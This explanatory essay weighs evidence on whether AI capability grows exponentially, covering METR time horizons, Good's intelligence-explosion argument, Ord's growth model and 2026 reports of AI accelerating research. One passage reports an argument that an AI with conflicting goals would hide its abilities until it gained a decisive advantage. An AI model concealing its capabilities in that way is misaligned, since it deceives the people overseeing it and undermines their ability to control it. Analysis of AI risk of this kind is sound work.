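The length of a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty from which of 26 AIs solved which of METR's 228 tasks, and compared it with how long the tasks took humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, while outside that range each doubling of length adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. They still accept that the horizon has grown exponentially.

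Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects the models of the GPT-4 period most. It doesn't flatten the overall trend, because the AI abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated, suitably rescaled, almost exactly reproduce METR's plot. But they warn that tasks longer than those METR had used might follow a different pattern.

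METR (2026) also acknowledges that improving at very long tasks can make a model appear worse at short ones, because a single number, *β*, sets the slope of the whole success curve. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which can reduce the task length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

The doubling time also depends on the test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Growth is still exponential under this restriction, but much slower. METR also found exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

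### Tests and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and people do them with little background knowledge, like new employees. Most paid work is messier. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

The models did badly on the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in November. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to invent new evaluations and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

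Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use in their own research. Naam used the models' ECI scores to estimate their METR horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. These estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that models handled at that rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

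If the ratio were constant, real work would follow the same exponential trend a few years behind, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. His evidence covers only a few months, and he compares the companies' figures with estimates rather than with horizons that METR measured. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks researchers give AI may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no model can reach an 80 per cent threshold.

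### Whether any measure has equal steps of capability

In his Effective Altruism Forum post on the missing y-axis, Gregory Lewis gives the best current defence of Kelly's claim that there is no metric for intelligence. He argues that a doubling of the time horizon, or a gain of ten ECI points, doesn't always represent the same increase in capability, though he doesn't deny that time horizons have doubled.

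Lewis first shows that METR's result follows closely from a much simpler measure, the proportion of tasks that each model solves. Every extra 6 percentage points goes with about one doubling of the model's horizon, so the horizon has risen exponentially while the proportion has risen in roughly straight lines. He suggests that this is because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so an AI that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon. On this view, the exponential growth comes from the pattern of human working times and not from AI.

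Lewis also thinks that equating the time horizon with capability has an absurd consequence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a minor update would have been a greater advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

The second argument is less persuasive than the first. Whenever a quantity more than doubles, its latest gain is larger than its entire previous total, so the example assumes that capability cannot double as quickly as the horizon does. Lewis concedes that our intuitions may be logarithmic, like our sense of loudness, and that time may be the right measure. For someone paying for work by the hour, an AI that can do jobs twice as long may well be worth twice as much.

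The ECI has the same problem, because its steps are equal only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Epoch AI has to assume this. Lewis also suggests another explanation for the 2024 acceleration. The benchmarks introduced since then separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones, so the same improvement in a model could raise its score more. METR's set similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones, so the ECI and the time horizon may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. This would also explain why WeirdML, which is a single test throughout, shows no acceleration. But it would explain only the acceleration, and the horizon was already doubling before 2024.

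Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure intelligence. Toby Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence. A model would have an infinite time horizon if its chance of success never fell below half, however long the task. It could then do much of what human experts can do given enough time. But METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take human experts, so it cannot include a problem that no expert could ever solve.

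## Whether arguments about AI risk need exponential growth

Kelly treats the lack of an exponential trend as a reason not to expect an intelligence explosion or to worry much about AI. But many arguments about AI risk require only that AI eventually outperform people at things that matter. Others do depend on an explosion, but in those arguments the explosion would come from a feedback loop that had hardly begun when Kelly wrote.

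### Risks that do not depend on speed

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly's essay in 2017 with *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by Princeton's CITP. He argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, because it "only needs to outperform us". It doesn't have to resemble human intelligence or grow without limit.

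Kelly claims that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and Felten answers with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and hard. These skills don't reduce to a single number, yet every center fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is clearly the better player. This comparison only requires ranking players on each skill, so the same kind of comparison works for intelligence even if nobody ever finds a metric for it.

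The example doesn't help when each side is better at something, which is how Felten describes people and machines now. He expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another. A reader objected in a comment on his post that we know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence. But an AI that could outwit the people trying to control it could be dangerous even if it were worse than us at other things, such as writing novels.

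*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post answering Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, considers only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world. It concedes that Kelly is probably right about the lack of evidence for exponential growth, but argues that linear or irregular growth could still become too fast for people to follow once an AI has been improving itself for a while. An AI whose goals conflicted with ours would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it had a decisive advantage, so years of gradual progress could look like an explosion to everyone else.

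Linear growth in AI intelligence outpaces oversight only if oversight improves more slowly, and the post gives no evidence of how fast oversight improves. The argument about hiding also assumes that AI systems will have conflicting goals and the skill to conceal what they can do. Kelly's objection doesn't address either assumption, because growth curves can't show whether they are true.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that requires neither deception nor a sudden leap in AI capability. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they need people less. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Competition pushes institutions to replace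 people wherever AI is cheaper, so humanity could permanently lose its influence through a series of individually sensible decisions.

One objection is that pensioners and shareholders already keep their rights and incomes without working. The reply is that the courts and governments protecting those rights still depend on people who work. Whichever is right, the argument requires AI to become a good substitute for human labour in most roles, and it applies equally whether that takes five years or fifty.

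### Good's argument for an explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

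Good's argument concerns what happens once machines can design better machines. Until then, people do most of the design work, so the trend in AI progress mainly reflects the number of researchers, their budgets and their computers. AI could improve slowly for decades and still undergo an intelligence explosion once machines take over that work. It could also improve exponentially for decades without one, if machine designers turn out to speed up progress only a little. So neither Kelly's failure to find a doubling in 2017 nor the doublings of METR's time horizon since 2019 settles whether Good was right.

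The loop might be hard to see in advance because most of the acceleration could come when AI is doing nearly all of the research. Suppose AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI's share is 10 per cent, research goes 1.1 times as fast as before. At 50 per cent it goes twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times.

### How the growth equation works

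Good did not say how strong the loop has to be. Ord begins with a standard equation for this, in which *A* is an AI's capability and *k* is a constant:

rate of improvement of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The exponent *r* describes how much a better AI helps to improve AI further. When capability doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^*r*. If *r* is 0, a better AI does not speed up improvement, and growth is linear. If *r* is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite by a definite date. The table shows four cases in which capability starts at 1 and initially improves by 0.5 a year.

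| Year | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the last column, capability quadruples in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many quadruplings fit into four years. Each quadrupling adds the same amount to the logarithm of capability, so the logarithm also becomes infinite at the end of year four. In the exponential column, every quadrupling takes 2.8 years, so the logarithm rises in a straight line.

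In several recent models, *A* is an AI's computational efficiency, because that is easier to measure than its intelligence. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty slows it down. Ord points out that this would be an explosion of AI labour, not necessarily of intelligence.

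In the equation, improvement is continuous, but in practice it comes in cycles. An AI helps design its successor, which developers must train before it can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle its *generation time*. If no cycle can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability can't become infinite in that year. A literal singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.

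Ord thinks this very unlikely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to develop, while better training methods take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He finds it plausible that growth would be super-exponential for a time as AI took over the research and shortened the cycles, then settle into a new and much faster exponential once the cycles could shrink no further, and finally level off.

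Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether one occurs depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability nobody has yet observed.

### Doubts about the feedback loop

Felten thinks machines will almost certainly surpass us eventually, but he doubts there will be an intelligence explosion. In a separate post for Princeton CITP, he notes that even the exponential growth in computing power under Moore's law has changed society only gradually. His main example is chess, where exponentially growing computing power produced a linear rise in Elo ratings. If designing AI has similar returns, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Intelligence then grows over a time *T* roughly as *T* × log *T*, barely faster than linearly.

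Felten's example relies on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, but Good's argument could also fail on a different scale. Suppose performance at designing AI rises with the square root of intelligence, as chess strength might with computing power. Then *r* is 0.5, and growth follows the second column of the table, well short of an explosion. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though he says we can't know. He concludes that people who predict an explosion have to explain why the loop would be strong enough.

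In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to be fast and stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. He compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. By this standard, even a well-established exponential trend in AI would not be enough evidence for an intelligence explosion.

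Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort.

The chip figures are less discouraging for Good's argument than they look. Research effort increased 18-fold, which is about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times in total. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. If AI systems had been doing the research, and their number had doubled with every doubling of capacity, the workforce would have grown much faster than the problems got harder, putting *r* above 1 in the growth equation. This calculation ignores the money and time that new chip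 factories require, and AI software may have worse returns. But it shows that ideas can become harder to find without stopping an explosion, provided they don't become harder too quickly.

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* is closer to Kelly's objection. Chollet argues that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better tools for making discoveries, but its progress is linear. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years. He argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and he expects this to limit AI as it limits science.

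Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 1990s that AI could improve itself rapidly, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objects that the world economy has grown exponentially despite being full of bottlenecks. He broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science but attributes the pattern to bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. We can't enlarge a scientist's brain or copy the knowledge in it, so each new scientist has to start from scratch. An AI would not have these limits. Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers thought a thousand times faster, bottlenecks might reduce the gain in AI progress to a factor of 50, which would still be enormous.

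Neither side has a good measurement of the loop. Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear depends on a judgement that two half-centuries of physics were equally important, but there is no ratio scale for importance. Economic output has such a scale, but it isn't a measure of scientific progress. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 is a guess, but he is right that a bottleneck limits how much progress can speed up and doesn't necessarily keep it slow.

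### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

By 2026 researchers could look for the loop directly, because AI companies were using their own models to do research. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI posted in November, reports that in October the company's agents completed by themselves an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March.

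Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show what share of all research AI now does. OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

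Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company found no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

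The two statements conflict less if Kavukcuoglu used the term broadly, for any help that AI gives scientists in building its successors. AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, for instance if the work is also getting harder. His remark could also refer to gains made after the October analysis. Until Google publishes new figures, the October measurement is better evidence than his remark.

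METR's assessment of Anthropic provides the strongest evidence of a speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier figures understated Anthropic's models.

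*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If both central estimates are right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

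This extrapolation goes well beyond the measurement. Doubling the speed of research once makes each later advance arrive in half the time, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve. Good's argument requires the speed-up to keep growing as the models improve, and one estimate with such a wide range can't show that. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that the loop exists only in theory. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

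### Whether steady growth leaves decades

How long people have to correct their mistakes with AI depends on how far AI is from a dangerous level and how fast it is approaching that level. Neither can be worked out from the shape of the growth curve alone. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing exponentially at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. A quantity that starts at 1 and rises in a straight line by 100 a year takes ten. Kelly inferred in 2014 that people would have decades, on the grounds that AI was improving steadily rather than exponentially. He would need to know both the distance and the speed to reach that conclusion, and he says that nobody can measure intelligence.

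The Epoch index shows how fast steady growth can be. If it takes five years to notice a harm, agree on a rule and enforce it, the best models would gain 40 points in that time at their pace before April 2024, or 75 at their pace since. Both gains are well above the 24 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. Regulators would be applying the rule to models very different from those that prompted it, even though progress had been linear on this scale.

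AI's contribution to research can shorten the time further without any explosion. If a danger is 20 years away at the current pace of research, doubling that pace brings it to ten. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up that leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year. Ability might then jump more from one released model to the next, giving society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

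Slower growth would give people more time to learn from such harm, so Kelly is right that the growth rate matters. But more time helps only while people can still act on what they learn. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual change could weaken the institutions that would have to correct the harm, and people might steadily lose the power to respond even with decades of warning.
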